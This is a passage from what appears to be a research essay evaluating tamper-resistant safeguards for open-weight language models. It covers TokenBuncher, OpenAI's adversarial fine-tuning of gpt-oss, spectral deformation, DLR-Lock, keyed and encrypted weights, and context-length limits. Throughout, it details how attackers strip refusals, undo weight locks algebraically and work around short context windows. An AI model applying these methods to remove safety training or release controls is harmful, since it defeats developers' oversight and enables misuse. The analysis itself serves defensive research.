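Feng and colleagues then let the attacker respond to the defence. Unsafe answers stayed at or below 3.1 per cent with more random sampling, which makes attempts more varied, and with runs of up to 500 updates. The same was true with groups of eight or 16 attempts, though the researchers cut the number of questions per update to fit the GPUs' memory. Rewarding the model for higher entropy did no better, but only because of the added noise. Without the noise, that attack brought unsafe answers on StrongREJECT to 71.9 per cent and left maths accuracy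 at 87.8 per cent.

The attack worked best with unfamiliar questions, and training on harmful requests hidden inside role-play and invented scenarios raised unsafe answers to about 14 per cent. The defence held again after Feng and colleagues added a tenth of those requests to its training data, a step that is possible only before release. The adaptive tests also did not vary the attacker's learning rate, although Rosati and colleagues found that TAR could look strong or weak depending on that rate.

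The most important test for agents combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The attacker first fine-tuned the protected model on harmful answers for up to 2,000 steps, then ran 100 updates of reinforcement learning from various points in that fine-tuning. Harmful behaviour came back, but the model lost much of its maths ability. Adding SEAM's self-destructive loss made this damage begin after very little imitation. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can make the model as harmful as an unprotected one only if it loses much of its competence.

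The experiment didn't include the comparison needed to support that conclusion. The unprotected model went through reinforcement learning alone, without imitation first. In the earlier comparison, imitation at the same learning rate, though with a different batch size, removed most of the unprotected Qwen model's maths accuracy. At a tenth of that rate, its accuracy fell only from 89.4 to 87.6 per cent, and it still became more harmful. An attacker could use imitation at a low learning rate, mix in ordinary maths, and use reinforcement learning for the rest. Until someone runs that attack on both models, it isn't clear how much of the damage came from the defence.

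### What a harmful question would become

TokenBuncher's threat model excludes attackers with enough compute for full post-training. Feng and colleagues argue that someone who only wants to remove refusals has little reason to do it, because their attacks took between one and two GPU-hours, while they put instruction tuning from scratch at 500 to 2,560. But someone who wants an agent would normally be one of the excluded attackers, since agentic training is post-training. The *Glasseek* recipe took 1,776 GPU-hours, about a thousand times as many as the TokenBuncher attack on the 7-billion-weight model. Both make 12,800 attempts during reinforcement learning, but each attempt is a single answer in the TokenBuncher attack and a long search with many tool calls in *Glasseek*.

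The method also needs a set of requests that the model should always answer the same way. For requests about weapons or fraud, that answer is a refusal. For agents, the "harmful" request would be something like fixing a bug or comparing suppliers, which people also ask chat models about. The developer wants the model to discuss these topics at length and in varied ways, so the method can't suppress entropy across the whole answer.

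The developer could instead target only the decision to call a tool, by listing tools in the prompt during training, lowering the entropy of the first few tokens, and teaching the model to always explain the solution in prose. If the attacker's checker rewards only completed tasks, every attempt would then fail and GRPO would have no learning signal. But the attacker could describe the tools in an unfamiliar format, much as role-play got round the original defence, or write a scaffold that extracts commands from the prose. A short round of imitation learning would also teach the model to call tools.

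TokenBuncher adds noise only to responses to harmful questions, so the noise does not harm maths training. If the developer added it wherever a model might begin a tool call, a company training a customer-service assistant to look up orders could end up with a model that outputs nonsense.

In one respect, though, a developer who wants to prevent agentic training has an easier job than Feng and colleagues did. Their attacker's scoring model marks each answer on a continuous scale, so even slightly different refusals can get unequal scores, which gives the model something to learn from. Long agent tasks are often scored only as pass or fail, so the developer can stall training on them by making nearly all attempts fail, even if the attempts differ. Many chat models already come close to this on the hardest tasks. But a model that codes well will sometimes succeed on easy tasks, and an attacker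 can start training there.

### OpenAI's own attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most ambitious published attempt to retrain an open-weight model in this way, using its own gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing the model in August 2025, it trained it to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, with the software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

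The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general science questions held up. For biology, they added a web browser, specialist datasets and exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols. The model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing, but still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. It scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on all but one of the internal tests.

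For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges in a terminal. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. On a harder set of simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. Imitating another model's successful runs, or sampling several tool calls at each step and picking the best, added at most four percentage points.

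Most of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused tools, missed hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training did little to fix these problems, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as a general agent before release.

The experiment also doesn't show how hard it is to turn a chat model into an agent, because the attackers started with an agent and tried to specialise it. The model, gpt-oss, had no tamper-resistant safeguard for them to overcome. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in pretraining, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. Halving a dataset is far milder than the filtering O'Brien and colleagues used.

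Wallace and colleagues tried to produce the version of the model they feared, rather than only checking whether the released version behaves well. Other developers can copy this procedure. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal review group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the level the company calls High, at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also suggest that future releases may need methods to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and cite the early work on self-destructing models and TAR.

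### Testing the whole sequence

To find out whether any safeguard survives agentic training, researchers could add a controlled comparison to OpenAI's approach. They would take a chat model with little agent training, make a safeguarded copy, and train both to imitate the same successful agent runs. At five points during this training, including the start, they would begin a reinforcement learning run from each model and continue it until the scores stopped improving or the budget ran out.

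The most informative early measurement would be the share of groups of attempts that contain both a success and a failure. If this share is near zero for the safeguarded model before imitation training but matches the unprotected model's after a few hundred steps of it, the safeguard has only blocked reinforcement learning without prior imitation, which isn't how developers normally train agents. If the share stays lower throughout imitation training, the researchers can count how many extra attempts and GPU-hours the attacker needs to reach the same performance. They should let the attacker tune the learning rate, use easier tasks and partial credit, and mix ordinary chat and coding data into the imitation stage. They should allow the same adjustments for the unprotected model, or the comparison will again confuse damage from the defence with damage from a poorly tuned attack.

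Based on the *Glasseek* figures, one imitation run and five reinforcement learning runs would take 7,920 GPU-hours. Repeating them for two models with three random seeds each would take about 47,500 GPU-hours, or $119,000 at $2.50 an hour, before any tuning. That is well below the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker. A developer could start with the imitation runs and a few hundred attempts from each saved copy to check whether successes are still rare before paying for the reinforcement learning runs.

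## Whether weights can be published in a form that gradient training cannot use

Most of the safeguards so far depend on distinguishing agent data from ordinary coding data. A developer could avoid that problem by publishing weights that are hard to train on any data. The published model would compute the same outputs as the original, but training it, whether by imitation or by reward, would either be very slow or diverge and wreck the model. This is possible in principle because many different sets of weights compute the same function, and some are much harder to train than others.

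### Why steep weights are hard to train

A single weight shows the idea. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w = 2, and the developer replaces w with two numbers, a = 10,000 and b = 0.0002. Their product is still 2, so the output stays the same. With an input of 1, a target y and the loss ½(ab − y)², the curvature with respect to b (the second derivative, or how fast the slope changes) is

a² = 10⁸.

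Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in b by 1 − η · 10⁸, where η is the learning rate. If η is above 2 × 10⁻⁸, the error grows with every step.

A rate that small works for b, but the model's other weights have ordinary curvature and would barely change. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, has a different problem because it changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, one step changes b, and therefore the output, by about 5 per cent. The same step on the original weight would have changed the output by 0.0005 per cent.

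In a real model the weights form matrices, and a matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature satisfies

σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(θ) · σ(B) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂.

H is the matrix of second derivatives, and σ₁(θ) is the largest singular value of a weight matrix θ. A and B depend on the surrounding layers, and the angles measure how well the directions of the matrices line up. Unless a cosine is close to zero, raising σ₁(θ) raises the curvature. Even with a smooth, convex loss and the best gradient-only method, the guaranteed number of training steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so increasing the curvature by a factor of 10⁸ multiplies that number by 10,000.

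Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), starts by factoring a weight matrix as θ = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. It multiplies the largest few by a number α to get Σ̃, then publishes two matrices instead of one:

θ′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ and K = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ.

Applying θ′ and then K gives the same result as θ, because Kθ′ = θ. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models stop learning when the learning rate falls below about 10⁻⁶, so a developer can start with α at around a million and adjust it by testing. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds and, unlike TAR, used no simulated attacks. Scores on the general benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with α at a billion.

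### Training on the deformed weights

In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues deformed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. They ran every attack with three random seeds and several learning rates, and counted a run as diverged once the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, doubled. The table gives the lowest multiplier they tried that made every run diverge.

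| Model and training | Optimiser | Multiplier α |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning biology | AdamW | 2,500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | AdamW | 1,000,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b, LoRA | AdamW | 10,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sophia | 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdaHessian | 10,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Muon | 100,000 |

AdamW is a common variant of Adam. The other three optimisers estimate the curvature or reshape each update, so they seemed more likely to work on a steep surface. Muon worked best, but it also failed once the multiplier was high enough.

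A multiplier that is too low can make training faster. At the lowest learning rate, ordinary gpt-oss-20b took 580 steps to reach the attack's target. With the multiplier α at 1,000, the runs took about 16 steps on average, and although at least one of them diverged, the average score was above the target. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up learning as long as the steps remain stable. A developer would therefore have to test each release and choose a multiplier well above the range that speeds up training.

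### How an attacker flattens the surface again

The attackers in these tests trained the file without altering it first. Someone who knows the method can undo it without any training. In the one-number case, multiplying 10,000 by 0.0002 gives back the 2, and in the full model, multiplying K by θ′ gives back the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to hide the pairs. If the developer treated only a few layers, the attacker could in principle also freeze them and train the rest, because gradients that pass through an unchanged pair are the same as in the original model.

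A developer might try to disguise the pairs, but Rosati and colleagues prove that the attacker doesn't need to find them. Let M be the largest singular value in a network with n weight matrices. By adding at most (k − 1) · n linear layers, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

without changing the outputs. For example, the attacker can split 10,000 into 100 × 100, and 0.0002 into 0.01 × 0.02. The four numbers still multiply to 2, but the highest curvature for any one of them falls from 10⁸ to 40,000, so training can take steps over a thousand times larger.

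Raising the multiplier helps the defender little, because the number of layers an attacker must add to restore training grows only with the multiplier's logarithm. When Rosati and colleagues deformed one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one added layer was enough to restore training at a multiplier of 10⁵, two at 10⁶ and three at 10⁹.

The attack takes more compute when the developer deforms every layer, because moderately large singular values compound from one layer to the next. On a model with 360 million weights, undoing multipliers of 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁷ increased the size of the deformed model by factors of about four, six and ten. In the last case, the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The lock had stopped training altogether, but after the attack it only made training take about 2.8 times as long, assuming the number of steps stays the same. An attacker who could find and merge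 the pairs would avoid even that slowdown.

The theorem covers any rewrite that keeps the outputs nearly unchanged and slows training by raising the curvature. Under a companion theorem, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, provided that the inputs are bounded and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives do not amplify differences much. The proofs are for simple feed-forward networks and extend to common architectures under further technical conditions.

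Rosati and colleagues conclude that the attack works against any safeguard that relies on making training converge slowly. This conclusion depends partly on their view that raising the curvature is the only practical way to slow convergence, which the theorem doesn't prove. The theorem also doesn't cover filtered training data or designs that increase the compute needed for each training step.

A developer could also use training to look for steep weights, in the hope that no simple formula would undo the result. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), with 29 penalty settings and three learning rates. No run produced weights that were both steep and faithful to the original function, although simple rescaling shows that such weights exist. Gradient descent seems to be bad at finding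 weights where gradient descent itself fails, which this approach requires.

### Making each training step expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple instead make training use more memory. A running model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but training has to keep or recompute them to calculate the gradient. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of about 140 thin layers that together have roughly as many weights as the block. The developer trains each chain to imitate its block, then trains the chains together to match the original model's outputs. During training, the chains need on the order of d/r times as much memory as the original blocks, where d is the width of the model's internal representation and r is the width of the thin layers.

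Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text. The unlocked model matched the locked model's best result with 4.8 times fewer tokens. Because the locked model also has to recompute intermediate results, it needed 6.4 times as much arithmetic. It took 109 times as much GPU time, which the team treats as an upper bound because the software was not optimised. The lock also lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent. Models that the team had pretrained itself, and could therefore lock using their pretraining data, stayed closer to their original scores.

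The results on source code are more relevant to agents. For a model with eight billion weights, the locked version needed 1.6 times as many tokens and 26.6 times as much GPU time as the unlocked version. Any difference in final quality was smaller than the variation between seeds, so the lock did not visibly limit how well the model could learn code.

Some of the resistance may also come from poorly chosen fine-tuning settings. In a separate test on a 1.7-billion-weight model, replacing each block with a single layer slowed learning per token as much as replacing it with 142. The long chain of layers adds memory and time, but its length doesn't explain why the model learns less from each token. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the slower learning to a mismatch between the new architecture and standard fine-tuning settings. They varied the learning rate and its schedule, but an attacker who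 searched more widely might find better settings.

DLR-Lock would probably slow reinforcement learning less than imitation learning, because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. This step requires no gradients, and DLR-Lock is designed to keep it fast. With the team's own software, the locked eight-billion-weight model took 1.22 times as long as the unlocked model to process prompts of 32,768 tokens.

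An attacker can also train ordinary blocks to imitate the chains, reversing the developer's procedure. On Qwen3-0.6B this took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ used to lock the model and about 50 times as many as the fine-tuning run. That makes no sense for someone planning one small fine-tuning run, but agentic training is much larger, so the extra computation would be a smaller share of the total.

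A nine-billion-weight model is 15 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B. If the number of tokens needed to unlock it also grew 15-fold, unlocking would take about 1,170 GPU-hours on the same assumptions as the earlier estimates. That would bring the attacker's total to about 1.7 times the *Glasseek* budget of 1,776 GPU-hours. If the number of tokens stayed the same, unlocking would take only 78 GPU-hours, and the total would be 1.04 times the budget. Training the locked model directly would take more compute than unlocking it first, because a 26.6-fold slowdown would raise *Glasseek*'s 240 GPU-hours of imitation to nearly 6,400.

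These figures are probably too low. They leave out the compute needed to run the locked model as the teacher, and the recovered model was still improving when the runs ended. The attacker also had the text the developer used for locking, and recovery was less efficient with other web text. But only one person has to unlock the model. As Sakamoto and colleagues point out, that person can share the unlocked model with everyone else, for whom the multiplier is then 1.

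### Low precision, rewritten formulas and secret keys

A simpler idea is to publish only a low-precision copy of the weights, but an attacker can still train that copy. A four-bit format allows 16 values per weight before scaling, and a typical training step is much smaller than the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding erases the step. An attacker can avoid this by copying the values into a 16-bit format and training there, or by leaving them frozen and training a LoRA adapter in higher precision alongside them.

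OpenAI published gpt-oss with most of its weights stored at about four bits each. *Surprise Masking* (2026) nevertheless describes training a LoRA adapter for the 20-billion-weight version for 1,125 steps on a single GPU, using 16-bit arithmetic. A search found no study that tested low precision as a safeguard, but the obvious attack, training an adapter on top of low-precision weights, is already a routine way to save memory.

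Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, replace some of the weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a function by a polynomial. Part of a feed-forward block applies an activation function, Act, and multiplies the result by weights W. The published file instead contains

Θₙ = W · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

for each hidden unit, where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative, z₀ a fixed reference point and b the unit's original offset. With terms up to the eighth order, Llama-3-8B kept its accuracy but took about ten times as long per token. The delay is deliberate, to discourage large-scale use without permission. Wang and colleagues claim that nobody can reconstruct W from the coefficients, and that LoRA cannot work without the original weights.

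Both claims look doubtful. Dividing the second coefficient by the first removes W:

Θ₂ / Θ₁ = Act″(z₀ + b) / (2 · Act′(z₀ + b)).

The activation function and z₀ are public, so the only unknown is b. An attacker can solve for b, use the higher coefficients to resolve any ambiguity, and then divide to recover W. LoRA doesn't strictly need W, because gradients pass through a polynomial and the attention layers keep their original weights. Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could reconstruct the missing values, and it left Mistral-7B with an average accuracy of 7.8 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent originally. This is evidence that training can't recover the weights, but it doesn't rule out recovering them algebraically.

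Other researchers try to keep fine-tuning possible for people with a secret key. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026), the key is a mask that marks which weights to update. Fine-tuning GPT-2 and TinyLlama without the mask gave substantially worse results than fine-tuning ordinary versions. But Sakamoto and colleagues note that the masked and ordinary models both scored near chance on two-option tasks before fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show that the mask preserved the model's quality. They also suspect that simple statistics of the weights would reveal the mask.

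*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that accuracy falls to near-random when someone fine-tunes a model without the key, but it leaves large language models to future work. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* studies keyed rewrites that preserve a model's function exactly, and proves a gap in editing difficulty for one type of edit in a two-layer linear model. Such rewrites are weak wherever one matrix directly follows another. Sakamoto and colleagues show that an attacker can multiply the two matrices and factor the product in a standard way, which gives the same result whatever key the developer used.

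### Encrypted weights and copied behaviour

A developer can also stop users from reading the weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to do this. Software can decrypt the weights only inside a verified secure area of a processor, the model can require a chip's unique physical fingerprint to run correctly, or a manufacturer can build the weights permanently into the silicon. *LLA* (2025) presents a version that alters some of the weights according to a secret key, so that the model works only on an accelerator with matching circuits.

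Encryption is the strongest barrier to gradient training discussed here, since nobody can compute gradients for weights they cannot read. It depends on the security of the hardware, not on the shape of a loss surface. But the user can still run the model on many prompts and train a new one to imitate the answers. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) acknowledges that its hardware locks do not prevent this kind of copying, although it takes significant resources.

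An attacker can also use distillation, which helped the developer make unlearning last, because the copy has ordinary weights. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that copying a model from its outputs alone costs about as much as pretraining a comparable one, so copying barely changes the ceiling on the cost multiplier. Fine-tuning another open-weight model on the locked model's answers would be cheaper, but the result might not be as good.

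A lock that preserves every output also preserves any agent skills the model already has, so anyone can put the locked model in a scaffold without copying it first. If the weights are readable, users can also change the model's internal activations while it runs, which *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes as taking far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

### When such a release stops being open

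A perfect lock would let people run a model but not retrain it. Sakamoto and colleagues list four benefits of open weights: running the model on different hardware and software, inspecting it, reusing it as a starting point, and fine-tuning it. They claim that DLR-Lock restricts only fine-tuning, but people who use a model as a starting point mostly do so by training it further, so the lock restricts two of the four benefits.

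| Form of release | Run it on ordinary hardware | Read the weights | Fine-tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral deformation | Yes, but simple quantisation breaks it | Yes | After undoing the deformation |
| DLR-Lock | Yes, somewhat slower | Yes | At a higher cost |
| Four-bit weights only | Yes | Yes, but rounded | Yes, in higher precision |
| Taylor series | Yes, up to ten times slower | Partly rewritten | Probably, despite the claims |
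| Encrypted and tied to hardware | No | No | Only if the developer allows it |

The first row includes a drawback that the benchmarks don't measure. Rosati and colleagues report that quantisation (storing the weights in fewer bits) fails as an attack because it destroys the deformed model. Many people quantise open-weight models to run them on a laptop or a single graphics card, so this fragility would also affect users who have no interest in training.

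The bigger drawback is that the lock also hinders fine-tuning for ordinary purposes. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues described the first version of the method as a global lock on training for any downstream task. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same barrier as someone building an agent. The hospital could undo the deformation as easily as the agent builder could, but then the lock would stop only people who didn't know how to undo it.

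The 2026 paper suggests that later methods might tie the steep directions to particular kinds of data and leave other training unaffected. A developer who tried this with agent trajectories would again have to separate those trajectories from ordinary code. Alternatively, the developer could publish the locked file and give trainable weights to approved users, who would have to keep them private. Anyone could then download and run the public version, but fine-tuning would be closed to everyone except approved applicants.

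## How far limits on context length and interface hold

A developer can make a model badly suited to agent work without making its weights hard to train. It can give the model a short context window (the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once) or an interface with no obvious way to call a tool. A short window also saves money, because developers usually add longer ones in a separate stage of training. Tu and colleagues found that this stage used between 20 billion and 800 billion tokens.

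### Why a short window hinders an agent

A chat model can often answer a question from a few hundred tokens of text. An agent's input also contains the scaffold's instructions, every action so far and every result. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, says that a typical task takes his company's agent, Manus, about 50 tool calls. Suppose that the instructions, tool descriptions and task take up 2,000 tokens, each action 150 and each result 600. The whole run then comes to

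2,000 + 50 × (150 + 600) = 39,500 tokens.

A 4,096-token context window fits two complete calls, and an 8,192-token window fits eight. The simplest scaffold drops the oldest steps when the window is full, so by the twentieth call an agent with the 8,192-token window no longer has the first ten in context. It may reread files or retry a repair that has already failed. Ji advises keeping failed actions in context because the agent is then less likely to repeat them.

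Real runs vary widely around this example. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues tested two closed models on SWE-bench Verified in *You don't need long context* (2026). With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the median run reached 32,000 tokens and the longest reached 200,000. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the median run reached 18,000 and the longest reached 173,000.

### How interpolation stretches the window

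Llama, Qwen and many other open-weight models encode position by rotation. To decide which earlier tokens matter, the model compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier one. It splits these vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates pair j of the token at position m by the angle

m · θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d)

and d is the length of the vector. Some pairs therefore turn quickly and others very slowly. For given content, the result of comparing positions m and n depends only on the distance m − n.

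The formula works for any position, but the model has only learned to handle the distances it met in training. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, found that LLaMA's predictions became about as bad as an untrained model's beyond its window of 2,048 tokens. Their remedy squeezes the new positions into the old range. If f(x, m) is the vector x rotated for position m, L is the old window and L′ the new one, the model uses

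f′(x, m) = f(x, m · L / L′).

Position interpolation can extend a model trained on 4,096 positions eightfold, to 32,768, by rescaling positions so that 32,000 becomes 4,000, which is inside the trained range. Neighbouring tokens are then only an eighth of a position apart, but the rotations that encode position change smoothly, so the model adapts quickly. With interpolation, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on 128 A100 GPUs extended LLaMA's window from 2,048 to 32,768. Fine-tuning on longer text without interpolation had extended the effective window only to 2,560 after more than 10,000 steps.

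Interpolating every pair equally blurs the fast-turning ones, which encode the order of nearby tokens. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that quality starts to fall when the context is stretched beyond about eight times its original length. YaRN does not change the fast pairs and interpolates the slow ones. It extended Llama 2's context from 4,096 tokens to 65,536 in 400 training steps and to 131,072 in another 200. A variant more than doubles the window without fine-tuning by adjusting the scaling as the input grows.

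*LongLoRA* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reduced the hardware needed to extend a model's context length. During training, each token attends only to a group of nearby tokens, and the attacker or developer updates only LoRA matrices and a few small layers. One machine with eight A100s could extend Llama 2 7B to 100,000 tokens, or Llama 2 70B to 32,768.

*EndPrompt* (2026) extends a model's context length using only short training texts. It adds a short closing phrase to a passage of at most about 8,000 tokens and gives the phrase position numbers from near the end of a 64,000-token document, which trains the model to compare distant positions. Training on a billion tokens this way, on one machine with eight A800 GPUs, extended Llama 3 8B's context from 8,000 tokens to 64,000. The model then averaged 76.0 on RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long inputs, or 74.7 with half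 as many training tokens. Fine-tuning on full-length text gave 69.2.

Training a model of this size on a billion tokens takes about 33 GPU-hours and costs $83, under the assumptions used for the earlier estimates. The A800 is slower than those assumptions imply, so both figures may be three times higher. The extension would add only 2 to 6 per cent to the *Glasseek* budget.

Developers train for longer to extend a model's context length. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes extending an open model from 8,192 tokens to 262,144 in four steps. The low end of the budgets that Tu and colleagues list is 20 billion tokens, which would take about 750 GPU-hours for a nine-billion-weight model and give a cost multiplier of 1.4, before the extra compute for long inputs. Training on 800 billion tokens would take 30,000 GPU-hours, but typically only 25 to 30 per cent of the data is long-context, and an attacker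 has less need of the rest. Agentic training also uses long sequences, so it may provide some of the extension.

Very long context windows still require a lot of hardware. *Out of the Memory Barrier* (2026) identifies GPU memory as the main constraint and cites a 2025 project that used a 256-GPU cluster to reach four million tokens. But an agent run of 50 calls needs only about 40,000 tokens.

### Whether agents use the added length well

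A model that accepts 64,000 tokens may not use them all well, and the *EndPrompt* tests did not include agent runs. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), open-weight models started below the best closed ones and fell to negligible scores by a million tokens. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the task the same while adding material to the agent's environment, and performance generally fell as well.

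The number of steps may matter more than the number of tokens. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares agents with their full history, with a compressed history and with extra padding, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Padding had no clear effect on how quickly they declined. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent with the full history and 50 per cent with the compressed one. At those rates, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of two-step tasks would succeed on 61 per cent of 32-step tasks with the full history and 36 per cent with the compressed one. *ProgramDistill* (2026) also reports that agents do worse on longer chains of dependent repairs, even when context length is about the same.

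A larger context window alone won't turn a chat model into a good agent. But the compressed-history result supports limiting context as a defense, because it suggests that a short window hurts performance most on the long tasks where agents are already weakest.

### Working inside a short window

An attacker can also work around a short context window by changing the scaffold. Before the window fills, the scaffold can ask the model for a summary, then start a new conversation with only the task and the summary. It can save web pages and test logs as files and keep only the file names in the context. Manus drops the text of a page but keeps its address, and regularly rewrites a to-do list so that the plan stays near the end of the input. The scaffold can also split the task into subtasks and run each in its own context. In the token count above, five calls need 5,750 tokens, so each of ten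 five-call subtasks would fit in an 8,192-token window, with about 2,400 tokens left for notes from earlier subtasks.

Belcak and colleagues tested summaries on six benchmarks, with context limits from 48,000 tokens down to 8,000. Across 22 settings for each of the two closed models, scores ranged from 3.7 points below the full-history result to 5.6 above it. When they then started a new conversation after every action, Opus 4.5 resolved 70.2 per cent of issues on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0 with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 82.4 per cent, compared with 84.4. In a typical run, no conversation exceeded 7,000 or 8,000 tokens.

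Their results for open-weight models are less uniform. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved under each limit on conversation length.

| Model | No added limit | 48,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 67.8 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 70.0 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
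| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0 | 49.2 | 40.4 | 3.6 |

With their context limited to 16,000 tokens, four of the five models kept at least 80 per cent of their original score without special training in writing summaries. Qwen 3 Coder Next's score collapsed, mostly because the model writes so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries.

All five models have windows of at least 200,000 tokens, and most were already strong coding agents. The test therefore shows what a capable agent can do under a cap, not what someone can do with a short-window chat model. *ACM* (2026) reports that better context management makes a measurable difference only once the model can sustain long runs. A scaffold can make up for a small window but not for missing agent skill. At 4,096 tokens, even the one-action method would run out of room on typical coding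 tasks unless the scaffold also shortened the instructions and results.

Summaries can also leave out information that seems useless but may become important ten steps later. Belcak and colleagues got the best results from notes that repeated the task almost word for word and listed the plan, the next steps and the material still needed. This may be why their agents' performance suffered less than that of the agents in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* To avoid losing information, the system in *Context as an Environment* (2026) keeps the complete history outside the prompt and lets the model search it with code. But in *AgentLongBench*, whose puzzles require the agent to use every earlier clue, models with added memory systems mostly did worse than the same models with the full history.

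These methods are likely to improve whether or not anyone uses short windows as a safeguard. Belcak and colleagues calculate that generating a token with a 256,000-token window costs 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token one, so companies that run agents have a commercial reason to make short contexts work.

### Limits on the interface

If a developer leaves out the format that agents use for tool calls, an attacker can work around the omission, because a tool call is only text. The attacker can ask the model to write a command, then use a few lines of code to find and run it. The scaffolds that Belcak and colleagues used accept one ordinary command-line instruction per turn. A scaffold can also enforce a format. Ji describes writing the start of the model's reply, up to the beginning of the tool's name, and blocking the tokens that would lead to an unwanted tool. This guarantees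 that the model calls a tool, but not that it chooses well. Training on trajectories is meant to teach it to choose well.

A chat template is the set of markers that shows a model where each speaker's turn begins. If the developer publishes a base model without one, the attacker has to write a template and teach the model to follow it. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the model the template along with the task, so a missing template does not necessarily add a stage to agentic training.

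A cap on output length may be only a software setting that the attacker can change. If the developer has trained the model to stop early, the scaffold can prompt it to continue or have it write a long file in sections. Most agent actions are short anyway. Ji puts the ratio of input to output tokens in the agent Manus at about 100 to 1. The cap would hinder a model more if it needs to reason at length before each action, and the attacker might then have to fine-tune it on longer answers.

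A model that only classifies or embeds text is harder to turn into an agent because it cannot write commands. A classifier scores each of a few labels, and an embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A scaffold could list the possible actions and run whichever one scores highest, but that only works where a program can list the sensible options in advance.

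To make such a model write, the attacker has to add an output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. With internal vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that layer has about 524 million weights. Some models reuse their input table as this layer, so the attacker already has it. If the developer made the classifier by removing the last layer of a chat model, the remaining layers probably still contain most of what the model needs to write. A BERT-style model never learned to write from left to right, and teaching it would take far more training, so the attacker would probably do better to start with another model.

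### Settings and architecture

The best argument for these limits is that they can be useful without being permanent. Many people run a downloaded model with its default settings in software that someone else wrote. If the model has an 8,192-token window and no tool-call format, most coding agents will work badly with it, and a casual user will probably give up or pick another model. The limits deter these users only until someone publishes an extended version of the model.

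Context limits are harder to remove when they are built into the architecture. Some models let each token attend only to the previous thousand or so tokens. An attacker can lift that restriction, but then has to train the model to use more distant tokens. A state space model carries forward a fixed amount of information instead of looking back at every earlier token, so it has no such restriction to lift. Giving it full access to its history would mean adding and training attention layers, which is much more work than rescaling token positions.

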